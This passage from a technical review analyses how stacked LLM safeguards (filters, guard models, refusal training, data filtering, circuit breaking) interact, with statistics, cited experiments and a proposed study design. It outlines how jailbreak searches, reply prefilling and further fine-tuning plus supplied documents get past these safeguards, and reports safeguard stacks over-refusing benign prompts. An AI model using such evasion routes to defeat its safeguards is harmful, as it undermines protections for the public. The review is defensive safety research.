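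The intersection is a poor standard for "no interaction", because it falls even when the safeguards do nothing. The attack relies partly on luck, so two runs against the same unprotected model succeed on somewhat different requests. With a harm rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula for correlated failures gives the share of requests on which both runs succeed:

0.74 × 0.74 + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

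Two useless safeguards would therefore have an intersection of about 67%, although the true harm rate with both in place would still be 74%. That 7-point gap is close to the gaps of 7 to 9 points that Alotaibi and Ahmed found for their four pairs. Each further run lowers the intersection. If the requests vary in difficulty as much as they estimate, six runs against the unprotected model would all succeed on only about half of the requests, close to the 47% they found for the six safeguards.

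Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Luck in the search is a simpler explanation for most of the gap, particularly for the pair that combines the likelihood filter with the token-anomaly statistic, since neither blocked any prompts from the first attack. The Bliss model's predictions are within about 2 points of the results for all four pairs. Developers who want to know how safe a stack is should still attack the assembled stack, as Alotaibi and Ahmed advise.

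The six-member stack may show Bliss synergy, but this is far from certain. The prediction divides by the baseline five times, so it is very sensitive to error in the baseline. If the unprotected model's true harm rate were 77% instead of 74%, the predicted rate would be 53%, and the measured 57% would count as antagonism. A rate of 77% is well within the margin of error that Alotaibi and Ahmed report. It may even be closer to the truth, because the unprotected model faced a weaker attack. Attacks on the protected versions started from prompts developed against the unprotected model and then continued searching. For a pair of safeguards, the formula divides by the baseline only once, so the result is much less sensitive to this error.

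If the synergy is real, it has at least two possible causes. One is that a prompt has to satisfy all the filters at once, which makes the search harder. Another is that the six-member stack combines the refusal-priming prompt with the perturbation aggregator, and both change what the model generates. None of the four pairs includes both, so the experiment can't show whether this combination is responsible.

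### Interaction in false refusals

Safeguards can also interact in their side effects. A *false refusal* is a benign prompt that gets no answer, either because a filter blocks it or because the model declines. Bliss applies here to the share of benign prompts that get an answer. A combined false refusal rate above the prediction is still super-additive, but it is worse for users.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter shows no sign of such an interaction. They tested 250 safe prompts from XSTest. The model alone refused 3, the filter alone blocked 24, and together they stopped 27. A model that never refused would answer all 250, so Bliss predicts an answer rate of 98.8% × 90.4% = 89.3%, or 26.7 false refusals. HSA predicts 24. The keyword detector misclassified one of the model's replies, a harmless one about pineapples joining political parties, as one of the three refusals.

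The safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-member stack interact strongly. The stack refused 83 of 100 benign prompts. They calculated that independent safeguards would refuse 81, but this figure is too high because it counts the unprotected model's own refusals, 8 of the 100 prompts, once for every member.

Dividing by the baseline corrects this. The unprotected model answers 92% of the prompts. With the refusal-priming prompt it answers 61%, so this safeguard leaves 61/92 of the answers. Multiplying the 92% baseline by all seven safeguards' ratios gives a prediction that 32% of prompts will get an answer. Independent safeguards should therefore refuse about 68% of prompts, but the stack refuses 83%, which is well above that.

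| Benign prompts refused | Measured | Independence figure from the paper | Bliss with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safeguards, 100 matched prompts | 83% | 81% | 68% |
| Six without the guard model, same prompts | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| Seven safeguards, 400 prompts from another benchmark | 99.5% | 97% | 92% |

Bliss predicts that about 31 of the 400 other prompts will get an answer, but only 2 did.

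The benign prompts give much better evidence of interaction than the attacks do. Nobody searched for special wordings of these prompts, so every safeguard and the full stack received the same ones. Luck in the search and variation in prompt difficulty therefore can't explain the result. Of the 100 matched prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard on its own. If the safeguards had not affected each other, the stack would have refused only those 60, but it also refused 23 others.

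Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator are responsible. The priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator then runs altered copies of the user's prompt through the primed model and follows the majority. The probes also read activations that the priming prompt has changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test these explanations separately.

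The same mechanism could explain any synergy against attacks. A six-member stack that refuses 82% of benign prompts, when Bliss predicts 61%, may stop some extra attacks because it refuses more of everything. A tester who measured only harm would report that the safeguards reinforce each other, without noticing that they also refuse more benign prompts than predicted.

### A different attack or a different model

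Changing the attack reversed the ranking of the safeguards. Under the first attack, the guard model cut the harm rate from 74% to 3%, a fractional reduction of 96%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attempts under the second attack failed against the guard model, but 78% also failed against the unprotected model, so the fractional reduction was only about 12%. The refusal-priming prompt had no effect on the first attack but removed about two thirds of the harm from the second.

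The second attack tried far fewer candidate prompts, typically 24 per request compared with 720. The smaller search can explain why it succeeded less often against most safeguards, but not why it did better against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed think it did better there because its prompts were written in a different style. The first attack assembled prompts from stock sentences, which the guard model recognised as an attempted attack, whereas the second reworded the request until it looked harmless.

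The prediction for any pair depends on these rates. For the guard model with the refusal-priming prompt, Bliss predicts a harm rate of 3% under the first attack and 6% under the second. The priming prompt appears to add nothing under the first attack and to account for most of the reduction in harm under the second. Combining a guard model's result from one attack with a priming prompt's result from another would give a prediction that applies to neither attack.

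Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the first attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. Only 15% of attempts succeeded against the unprotected model. The correlation between two runs on that model ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, so there was no stable baseline for judging the safeguards, and most of the comparisons no longer worked.

Bliss also failed on this model because the 15% baseline harm rate was much too low. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried the prompts developed against the perturbation aggregator on the unprotected model, 42% succeeded. Compared with the 15% baseline, the aggregator appeared to raise the harm rate to 50% and the middle-layer probe appeared to raise it to 30%, but most of the apparent increase came from better attack prompts. With these figures, Bliss predicts that around half of the attacks will get through the six-member stack, even if the token-anomaly statistic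 does nothing, so the measured rate of 6.3% would count as enormous synergy. HSA is less affected because it doesn't use the baseline. It predicts 5.3%, the rate for the refusal-priming prompt alone, and the stack did no better than that.

A safeguard's block rate was also a poor guide to how much harm it prevented. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared attack prompts, but nearly all of those 514 would have failed anyway, so its results were almost identical to those of the unprotected model.

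False refusals could not reveal an interaction on Llama-2 either. The model refused half of the matched benign prompts before Alotaibi and Ahmed added any safeguard, and the seven-member stack refused all of them, which matched every prediction. Before running the full experiment, they advise attacking a model without safeguards and giving it benign prompts. If hardly any attacks succeed or hardly any benign prompts get an answer, the experiment cannot detect an interaction.

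## Experiments on filtered training data followed by safety training

Data filtering, unlike a run-time filter, can change how well later safety training works. Several groups have trained models on filtered data and then applied safety training. None of the experiments below uses refusal training as the second safeguard and measures harmful answers in all four arms. The experiment with the most complete figures uses a different technique instead of refusal training.

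### Filtering with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering the data to try to keep them from learning biology relevant to weapons. The strong version of their blocklist filter removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weaker version kept some of the flagged documents in the final stage. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some documents more than once.

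Their second safeguard was *circuit breaking*, which adds small trainable components to several layers of a finished model. These components are trained to keep the model's internal activations unchanged on harmless text. On text about the dangerous subject, they are trained to make the activations orthogonal to the original ones (pointing in an unrelated direction), so that later layers can't use them. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version with *latent adversarial training*, in which an algorithm disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and the model learns to resist.

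Circuit breaking is an imperfect stand-in for refusal training. Both come after pretraining, and further training can undo both. But refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it could answer, while circuit breaking, like filtering, makes it less able to answer them. The released models don't follow instructions, so a tester who wanted to pilot refusal training on them would first have to train them to chat.

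The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page by EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, gives the accuracy of all four arms on the remaining 868 questions.

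| Arm | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 43.0% |
| Strong filter alone | 35.4% |
| Circuit breaking alone | 29.5% |
| Both | 25.0% |

If we treat accuracy as the harm rate, HSA predicts 29.5% for the pair and Bliss predicts 35.4% × 29.5% / 43.0% = 24.3%. The measured 25.0% would then count as synergy under HSA and slight antagonism under Bliss. But a model would also score 25% by guessing.

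### The guessing floor

Suppose an unprotected model scores 50% on four-option questions, filtering alone lowers this to 35%, and circuit breaking alone lowers it to 30%. Bliss applied to the raw scores predicts

35% × 30% / 50% = 21%

This is below chance. A pair that removed every trace of the knowledge would still score about 25%, and the tester would report antagonism.

The solution is to apply Bliss only to the excess over 25%, because no safeguard can remove lucky guesses. In the example, the excesses are 25, 10 and 5 points, so Bliss predicts a combined excess of 10 × 5 / 25 = 2 points, or an accuracy of 27%.

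This follows from a simple model of guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4 = 25% + 75% × k

The excess is always three quarters of k, so applying Bliss to the excess is the same as applying it to the knowledge itself. HSA needs no correction, because subtracting 25 points from every score doesn't change which is lowest.

The table applies both versions of Bliss to the accuracies from EleutherAI.

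| Combination | Measured | HSA | Bliss on raw scores | Bliss on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0% | 29.5% | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Weaker filter, circuit breaking | 25.5% | 29.5% | 23.3% | 27.2% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.8% | 27.4% | 22.6% | 26.4% |
| Weaker filter, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 30.0% | 27.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |

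Bliss indicates antagonism for every pair when applied to raw scores. When applied to the excess, both Bliss and HSA indicate synergy for the two pairs with plain circuit breaking and antagonism for the two with adversarial training.

These results are not good evidence of an interaction. With 868 questions, the standard error of the gap between a measured score and the corrected Bliss prediction is about 1.8 points. Three of the four gaps are smaller than two standard errors. The fourth, at 3.7 points, is slightly larger, but the largest of four gaps could easily be that size by chance.

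The true floor may not be exactly 25%. O'Brien and colleagues used three models to find guessable questions. Based on the published scores, those models would still get 27% to 34% of the remaining 868 questions right from the answer options alone. However, they are much larger, and two of the combined models scored about 25%, so the floor for the smaller models is probably close to chance.

How strong the filter appeared also depended on the question format. In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues presented the four options to the model separately and counted the one it assigned the highest probability as its answer. The strong filter alone lowered accuracy on this test from 36.3% to 24.4%, removing all of the excess over chance, compared with 42% of it on the first test. Circuit breaking then had no excess left to remove, so the second test can't reveal whether it interacts with the strong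 filter.

Loewe additivity can't be applied to either test. EleutherAI lists several strengths of filter but only one strength of each kind of circuit breaking.

### Where the pair helped and what defeated it

O'Brien and colleagues report "useful synergies" between filtering and safeguards added after training, but they don't name a reference model. Their attacks mostly show that each safeguard covers a weakness of the other.

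O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models can use dangerous information in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even though the prompt contained the answer, and so did models with both filtering and circuit breaking.

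The result reversed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the kind of biology text the filter was meant to remove. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the new text was from Wikipedia and unrelated to weapons.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering also helped against prompts containing 16 worked examples and against attacks that alter the model's activations. It helped little, if at all, against further training, and results on ordinary questions were about the same.

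Pooling the attacks can make such a pair of mitigations look synergistic, just as pooling prompts of mixed difficulty can make a pair look antagonistic. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, every attack succeeds against the undefended model, half of the attacks use further training, and the other half put information in the prompt.

| Attacks | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both, if independent |
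|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Information in the prompt | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| All attacks | 55% | 60% | 15% |

Within each type of attack, Bliss predicts the measured result exactly, and neither safeguard has made the other work better. Bliss predicts 33% for the bottom row, so the measured 15% misleadingly looks like strong synergy.

The 15% would also be misleading because an attacker can use both methods. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further and then gave them the relevant abstract, and none of the models resisted this combined attack. Further training presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied the information the filter had removed. They point out that someone who can find the right passage could often just read it, so the model may add little help.

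### Refusal training after medical filtering

Rathi and Radford used actual refusal training, teaching chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests normally. They repeated this training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

Only one of their three filtering methods made refusal training more effective:

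- **Token replacement.** The model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did. It showed no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- **Loss masking.** In this variant, which leaves the medical tokens visible, the model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.
- **Document filtering.** Refusals spread to harmless subjects. The model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

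The third result matters most for current practice, because the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used also removes whole documents.

Rathi and Radford suggest that token replacement makes it easier for the model to refuse medical questions, because it only has to distinguish tokens it has learned from tokens it hasn't. Recognising toxicity is harder because the model has to distinguish toxic uses of familiar words from other uses, and it was trained on few toxic ones.

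To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. Classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This is expected if all medical text is similarly unfamiliar to a filtered model. A developer might therefore have trouble making a model refuse questions about one filtered subject but not another.

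This evidence explains how a filtered model could match an unfiltered one, but not why it would refuse twice as often, since the filtered models were still slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. The mechanism could also explain why document filtering did poorly, because documents that pass the filter still contain some medical terms, which makes familiar and unfamiliar content harder to distinguish. Rathi and Radford's experiments don't test that explanation directly.

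They had models for all four arms but didn't report the same measure of harm for each. Before refusal training, they graded whether answers to health questions were correct. Token filtering made correct answers 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times rarer according to a caption. After refusal training, they counted refusals. Applying either HSA or Bliss to harm requires knowing how often the refusal-trained models still gave correct answers.

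### Compliance and capability

A model gives a harmful answer only if it complies with the request and gets the answer right. As O'Brien and colleagues put it, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help even if it never refuses. The harm rate is therefore a product:

harm rate = c × q

Here c is the chance that the model complies, and q is the chance that its answer is correct when it does. The interaction ratio then splits into a part for compliance and a part for correctness:

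(cFR × c0) / (cF × cR) × (qFR × q0) / (qF × qR)

If filtering affects only correctness and refusal training affects only compliance, both parts equal 1 and Bliss holds exactly. This is another reason to prefer Bliss for this pair. Synergy requires one safeguard to change the other's effect, for example if filtering makes refusal training more effective.

The numbers below are hypothetical. Refusal training alone makes the model refuse 40% of requests, and filtering alone lowers correctness from 40% to 10%.

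| Arm | Complies | Correct when it complies | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Filtering alone | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal training alone | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Both, refusals unchanged by filtering | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Both, refusals doubled by filtering | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Both, refusals halved by filtering | 80% | 10% | 8% |

Bliss predicts a harm rate of 10% × 24% / 40% = 6%. If filtering doubles refusals, the harm rate falls to 2%, and the interaction ratio is 2/6, or 0.33, which is strong synergy. If filtering halves refusals, the harm rate is 8% and the ratio is 8/6, or 1.33, which is antagonism. HSA predicts 10%, so harm rates of 2%, 6% and 8% all count as synergy under HSA.

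Doubling a model's refusal rate reduces compliance more when the rate starts higher. Going from 40% to 80% refusals cuts compliance by two thirds, while going from 5% to 10% cuts it by only about 5%, from 95% to 90%. If refusal training alone makes a model refuse 95% of harmful requests, filtering can't double that rate. Rathi and Radford could find a doubling only because their unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions.

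More refusals don't necessarily mean less harm. In the example, suppose 100 people ask the model with both safeguards for help. If filtering leaves refusals unchanged, the model answers 60 of them and gets 6 right. If it also refuses 40 people who would have received wrong answers, it answers only 20 but still gets 6 right. Refusals double, but the harm rate stays at 6% and the interaction ratio stays at 1.

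Rathi and Radford's proposed mechanism makes this outcome quite plausible. If a filtered model refuses because a subject is unfamiliar, the extra refusals will tend to be for questions it couldn't have answered anyway. Their refusal counts are good evidence that token replacement can make refusal training more effective, but weak evidence that combining the two reduces harm synergistically.

### Training only on safe text

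Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that filtering can make later safety training less effective. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text and another only on text that scored 0. Both models then had the same chat training, about 10% of which was refusal examples.

Immediately after this training, all of Maini and colleagues' models complied with almost no harmful requests. To see how well the refusals lasted, they trained the models further on school mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals even though the problems are harmless. The model originally trained on all the text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model originally trained on only safe text complied with 43.8%.

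Those figures are hR and hFR, measured after the mathematics training. There are no matching figures for h0 or hF, but HSA can be applied without them. The pair did worse than refusal training alone, so it did worse than the better of the two safeguards, whatever filtering does alone. It is therefore antagonistic under HSA. It is also antagonistic under Bliss, unless filtering alone would raise harm by more than 13%.

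This is evidence about how long refusals last, not how well models learn them. The rates immediately after safety training are too close to zero to detect an interaction at that stage. Like the test of Beam, this one counts how often models comply, so it does not measure whether filtering makes their answers less accurate. A gap of 5 percentage points between two models could also be partly due to random variation in training.

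Maini and colleagues think the model trained on safe text did worse because it had never seen unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. In support, they report that adding harmful text rewritten with warnings and context reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request reduced it to 25.1%, and adding lessons on why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%. However, these additions don't isolate the effect of exposure because they also teach the model how to behave, as when the refusal dialogues train it to refuse during pretraining.

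*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared models that received these additions from the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or not at all. With the usual method of generating text, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before any chat training. The study had no model trained on unfiltered text, so it shows that safe text alone is worse than safe text with these additions, but not that it is worse than unfiltered text.

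### Knowledge and toxicity

The earlier studies of toxic text, by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues (2025), are consistent with Maini and colleagues' result. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a model needs exposure to harmful text only to control propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise information. This shouldn't apply to knowledge of science or engineering, which a model picks up from a small share of its training documents. If they are right, filtering out toxicity should make refusal training less effective, while filtering out knowledge should reduce harm without weakening refusal training.

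O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from Maini and colleagues, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other model to further training on harmful examples, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing such examples. Circuit breaking worked on both models. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the models were small and that larger ones may behave differently.

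The distinction is plausible, but the studies behind it differ in both what they filtered and what they measured. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether their filtered models answered correctly, while the work by Maini and colleagues and the work on toxic text examined how models respond to harmful requests. Either kind of filtering might both lower correctness and weaken refusals, and each study would have detected only the effect it measured. Rathi and Radford counted refusals after removing knowledge, and the result depended on the method. Their document filtering clearly made refusals worse even though it removed medical knowledge, not toxicity, so what was filtered can't be the whole explanation.

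A cleaner test would remove knowledge from one copy of a training set and toxicity from another, train a model on each, give both models the same refusal training, and measure compliance and correctness separately. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the compliance part of the interaction ratio would be above 1 for the toxicity filter and no higher than 1 for the knowledge filter.

Filtering out knowledge is also limited because a model can work out some of what the filter removes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an invented world of drugs and their effects. The filter kept statements that a certain drug leads to heart failure, which might be useful as warnings. It removed only the reverse statements, which start from heart failure and name a drug that causes it, because these directly help someone who wants to harm another person.

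After refusal training, the filtered model refused direct requests for such drugs. But when an attacker supplied the opening words of its reply, it gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time. After further training on harmless examples, the rate was 43.2%. The model had apparently learned to reverse the statements that remained. Both the filtered and unfiltered models received the same kind of safety training, and there were no results for models without it, so the study lacks the four arms required for a Bliss comparison.

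A stricter filter that removed every mention of harmful effects brought both attack rates close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. These percentages won't carry over to real systems, because the models had only 135 million parameters and the world was artificial. Real systems would probably still face the trade-off, since doctors need to know what makes a drug dangerous to avoid harming patients.

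## Designing an experiment on filtering and refusal training

None of the experiments above combined data filtering with refusal training and measured harmful answers in all four arms. This section proposes an untested design that would. Many of its procedures come from published studies, but the dose grid and the sham control are adapted from pharmacology and have no precedent in those studies.

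### Choosing the question first

A laboratory should start by deciding what it wants to know, because each reference model suits a different question and needs different measurements.

| Question | Reference model | What to test | Pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does adding the second safeguard reduce harm at all? | HSA | Each safeguard alone, and both | 2 |
| Does each safeguard work equally well when the other is present? | Bliss | The same three arms, plus neither | 2 |
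| Does a mixture work better than more of one safeguard? | Loewe | Several strengths of each safeguard alone, and mixtures | 4 or more |

The main analysis should use Bliss independence, because the claim that filtering and refusal training reinforce each other is about whether one changes how well the other works.

Loewe additivity is relevant to a developer who has to divide a limited budget between filtering and refusal training. Suppose the developer can reach a target reduction in harm either by removing 80% of the flagged text, with a burden of 8 units, or by adding 1,000 refusal examples, with a burden of 10. The burden might include money, lost knowledge and refusals of harmless requests. If it rises in proportion to dose and the safeguards are Loewe additive, half of each dose also reaches the target, but the burden is 4 + 5 = 9 units, more than for filtering alone. Under these assumptions,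 the isobole is straight and no mixture has a lower burden than the less burdensome safeguard alone.

With a combination index of 0.7, 35% of each dose would be enough, for a total of 6.3 units. With an index of 0.95, the same even mixture would take 8.55 units, so Loewe synergy doesn't guarantee a saving.

The laboratory should record its choice of reference model before it sees any results, because the same four harm rates can count as synergy under HSA and antagonism under Bliss.

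### The four arms

For HSA and Bliss, the laboratory pretrains one model on the full data and one on the filtered data. It then copies each model and trains the copy to refuse.

| Arm | Pretraining data | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | Full | Ordinary chat |
| Filtering alone | Filtered | Ordinary chat |
| Refusal training alone | Full | Ordinary chat and refusal examples |
| Both | Filtered | The same chat and refusal examples |

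Both pretraining runs should use the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the laboratory has to repeat some documents or add new ones. In the final stage of their weaker filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that contained blocklisted terms but that their classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, which is a useful control because the filtered model would otherwise also be trained on less science in general.

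All four arms need chat training because a freshly pretrained model tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. If only the refusal arms had chat training, refusal training might appear to make models more harmful because those models had learned to answer questions.

Sam and colleagues gave models from four pretraining conditions the same later training, which combined a general chat dataset with two safety datasets. In the proposed experiment, the arms without refusal training would get more ordinary chat examples instead of safety examples, so that every arm trains for equally long. The laboratory should also delete any refusals from the ordinary chat data, because otherwise the arm with neither safeguard would still get a little refusal training.

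Chat data could also teach a model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues ran their blocklist over the extra multiple-choice practice material before training their models on it. The laboratory should filter its chat data in the same way and use the filtered version in every arm. Refusal examples have to mention the dangerous subject, so the laboratory should instead check that neither the question nor the refusal reveals an answer.

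The refusal examples need harmless counterparts, or the model may learn to refuse everything. Rathi and Radford chose everyday requests with sentence structures similar to their health questions, which makes it harder for a model to tell the two apart by wording alone.

The filtered and unfiltered models that receive refusal training should be trained on the same refusal examples with the same settings. Tuning refusal training separately for the filtered model would show how well the two mitigations can work together, but it would not isolate the effect of filtering.

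### Changes for a run-time filter

With a run-time filter, the laboratory can skip the second pretraining run and switch the filter on or off instead.

The filter's threshold serves as its dose. With a fixed set of prompts and stored responses, a tester can score everything once and then calculate the harm rate at every threshold, so the dose-response curve takes almost no extra work. This shortcut fails if attackers adapt, because they would write different prompts against a stricter filter.

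Thresholds also need checking on more than one kind of harmless prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed set theirs so that each filter blocked 1% of 805 general instructions reserved for this purpose. But on harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, the middle-layer probe raised false refusals from 8% to 26%.

The filter doesn't change the model, so with fixed prompts, a departure from Bliss independence shows only how much the two safeguards overlap in the attempts they stop. It can't show that filtering made refusal training more or less effective.

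### What counts as a dose

Loewe additivity requires a quantity that the laboratory can supply in portions and that reduces harm steadily as it increases. For data filtering, the natural choice is the share of flagged text removed. The laboratory flags documents once, then removes a random selection of them so that the kind of text removed is the same at every level, much as diluting a drug lowers the dose without changing the drug.

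Another option is to vary the strictness of the classifier. Rathi and Radford did this, removing between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. But strictness affects the kind of text removed as well as the amount, because lenient settings remove only clearly medical tokens and stricter ones also remove doubtful ones. Their stricter filters also made models worse at predicting non-medical text.

The share of documents removed is still an awkward measure of dose because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. If 100 documents explain a technique, removing 50 may have little effect. The dose-response curve could stay nearly flat until the filter has removed almost all of them.

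Rathi and Radford found something similar when they added random errors to their classifier's labels. When the labels were accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were poor. The comparison is only approximate because their errors also caused the filter to remove harmless tokens. Still, the result suggests testing levels such as 0%, 90%, 99% and 100% rather than evenly spaced ones.

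The filters that O'Brien and colleagues compared would make a poor dose series. The researchers combined a strict and a lenient filter in all four possible ways across the two stages of pretraining. Accuracy on the main test of dangerous knowledge was 43.0% without filtering and between 34.0% and 36.8% with filtering. Using the strict filter in both stages gave 35.4%, and using the lenient one in both gave 35.3%. With 868 questions, differences this small between combinations could easily be chance. A tester would see one large drop between no filtering and any filtering, and couldn't estimate the dose that produces half of the effect.

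For refusal training, the dose could be the number of refusal examples, not counting duplicates, with the total number of training examples held constant. Since a training set with about 5% refusal examples can be enough to make a model refuse most harmful prompts, the doses should start low and grow by multiples, such as 0, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples.

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. In the study by Sam and colleagues, models that received safety material from the start of pretraining saw the most of it, but with the usual method of generating text, models that received it only after 20% or 60% of pretraining were often safer. This result is a good reason to measure the dose-response curve for refusal examples before relying on it. The study doesn't provide that curve, because timing and amount varied together and the material went into pretraining. If harm doesn't fall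 steadily with either dose, the laboratory should drop Loewe and report only HSA and Bliss.

### Sixteen models from four pretraining runs

Four levels of each safeguard, including zero, give a grid of 16 models.

| Flagged text removed | No refusal examples | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Neither | Refusal alone | Refusal alone | Refusal alone |
| 90% | Filtering alone | Both | Both | Both |
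| 99% | Filtering alone | Both | Both | Both |
| 100% | Filtering alone | Both | Both | Both |

Each row needs its own pretraining run, while each column needs only another round of later training. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours for one 6.9-billion-parameter run, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s. Four such runs would take about 62,500 GPU-hours, or 20 days on the same hardware. Building and applying the filter added less than 1% to the compute for a run.

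Later training uses far less compute than pretraining. If each of the 16 models trains on 100 million tokens of chat and refusal data, they process 1.6 billion tokens in total, about 0.3% of one 550-billion-token pretraining run. Doubling the number of refusal levels would give 32 models without more pretraining.

Testing takes more resources. Repeating Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack would mean trying about 216,000 candidate prompts per model, or about 3.5 million for the whole grid.

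Even four pretraining runs are barely enough to use Loewe. A Hill curve has three parameters (Emax, K and n), and the grid has only three non-zero filtering levels. The curve could pass through all three points even if it had the wrong shape, so a fifth or sixth filtering level would be more useful than extra refusal levels. A laboratory that can do only two pretraining runs should leave out Loewe and test several levels of refusal training on both models. It could then apply Bliss at each level to see whether the interaction ratio changes.

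### A sham control

The laboratory can check its methods by combining refusal training with itself. It randomly splits a set of 1,000 refusal examples into two halves, A and B, and treats them as if they were different mitigations. Of four models trained on the unfiltered data, one gets neither half, one gets only A, one gets only B, and one gets both. This requires no further pretraining.

Suppose the harm rate is 60% with neither half, 30% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 20% with both. Bliss predicts 30% × 30% / 60% = 15%, so the interaction ratio is 20/15, or 1.33. This apparent antagonism arises because the model has less left to learn from the second 500 examples after training on the first 500.

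Under Loewe additivity, A and B together should have the same effect as any other 1,000 examples from the same source. The laboratory can test this by training another model on 1,000 new examples from that source and comparing the harm rates. A difference too large to be explained by chance would mean that the examples aren't interchangeable, so their number is a poor measure of dose.

The split has to be random within each subject and style of request. If A contained all the virology questions and B all the chemistry questions, they would be two different agents. The laboratory also shouldn't adjust the filtering result by subtracting the sham's departure from Bliss. That departure depends on the shape of the dose-response curve, as the simulated drug screens showed, and filtering probably has a very different curve.

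### Keeping every arm off the floor

The safeguards should be weak enough for the combined arm to still produce some harmful answers. If the baseline harm rate is 80% and each safeguard halves it, the Bliss model predicts 20%, which leaves room for the measured rate to be higher or lower. If each safeguard instead removes 95% of the harm, the prediction is 0.2%, or two harmful answers in 1,000 attempts. If the pair then worked twice as well as predicted, it would produce one harmful answer instead of two, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance.

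The drawback is that an interaction at moderate strength may not persist at full strength, and developers want to deploy strong safeguards. The laboratory could add a full-strength combination to see whether anything gets through, but that result would provide little evidence about interaction.

The baseline also has to be high enough, and it depends on what the model knows. Rathi and Radford trained on educational web pages because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. They also found that models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for such tests, so the laboratory can't save money by shrinking the model below that size. O'Brien and colleagues added scientific text to their final training stage to raise the baseline.

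Using a harmless stand-in subject, such as medicine, lets the laboratory give the unprotected model plenty of knowledge without creating a dangerous system, but the result must then be confirmed on a dangerous subject.

### Measuring harm and false refusals

A response should count as harmful only if someone could use it. Counting every attempt to comply would hide most of the benefit of filtering, and measuring only multiple-choice accuracy would hide the benefit of refusal training.

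O'Brien and colleagues used a grading prompt that suits this purpose. A separate language model records whether the response is a refusal, then scores its correctness and specificity from 1 to 5. The top score for correctness means a person following the answer would almost certainly succeed. The laboratory could count a response as harmful if it isn't a refusal and scores at least 4 on both scales. By keeping the three results separate, it could also see whether an interaction comes from compliance or from correctness.

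Graders can create a false interaction if they make more mistakes in some arms than in others. The main grader that Alotaibi and Ahmed used declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader from another developer rated 167 of those harmful. Counting all 240 as harmless would have lowered the harm rate under the first attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards, but not at all for the guard model.

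In the proposed experiment, a grader would probably decline to grade answers most often in the unfiltered arms, where the answers contain more dangerous detail. The numbers below are invented.

| Arm | True harm rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 60% | 52% |
| Filtering alone | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal training alone | 20% | 12% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |
| Interaction ratio | 1.00 | 1.44 |

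The safeguards are independent, but the missing judgements make them look antagonistic. The laboratory should therefore send every declined case to a second grader.

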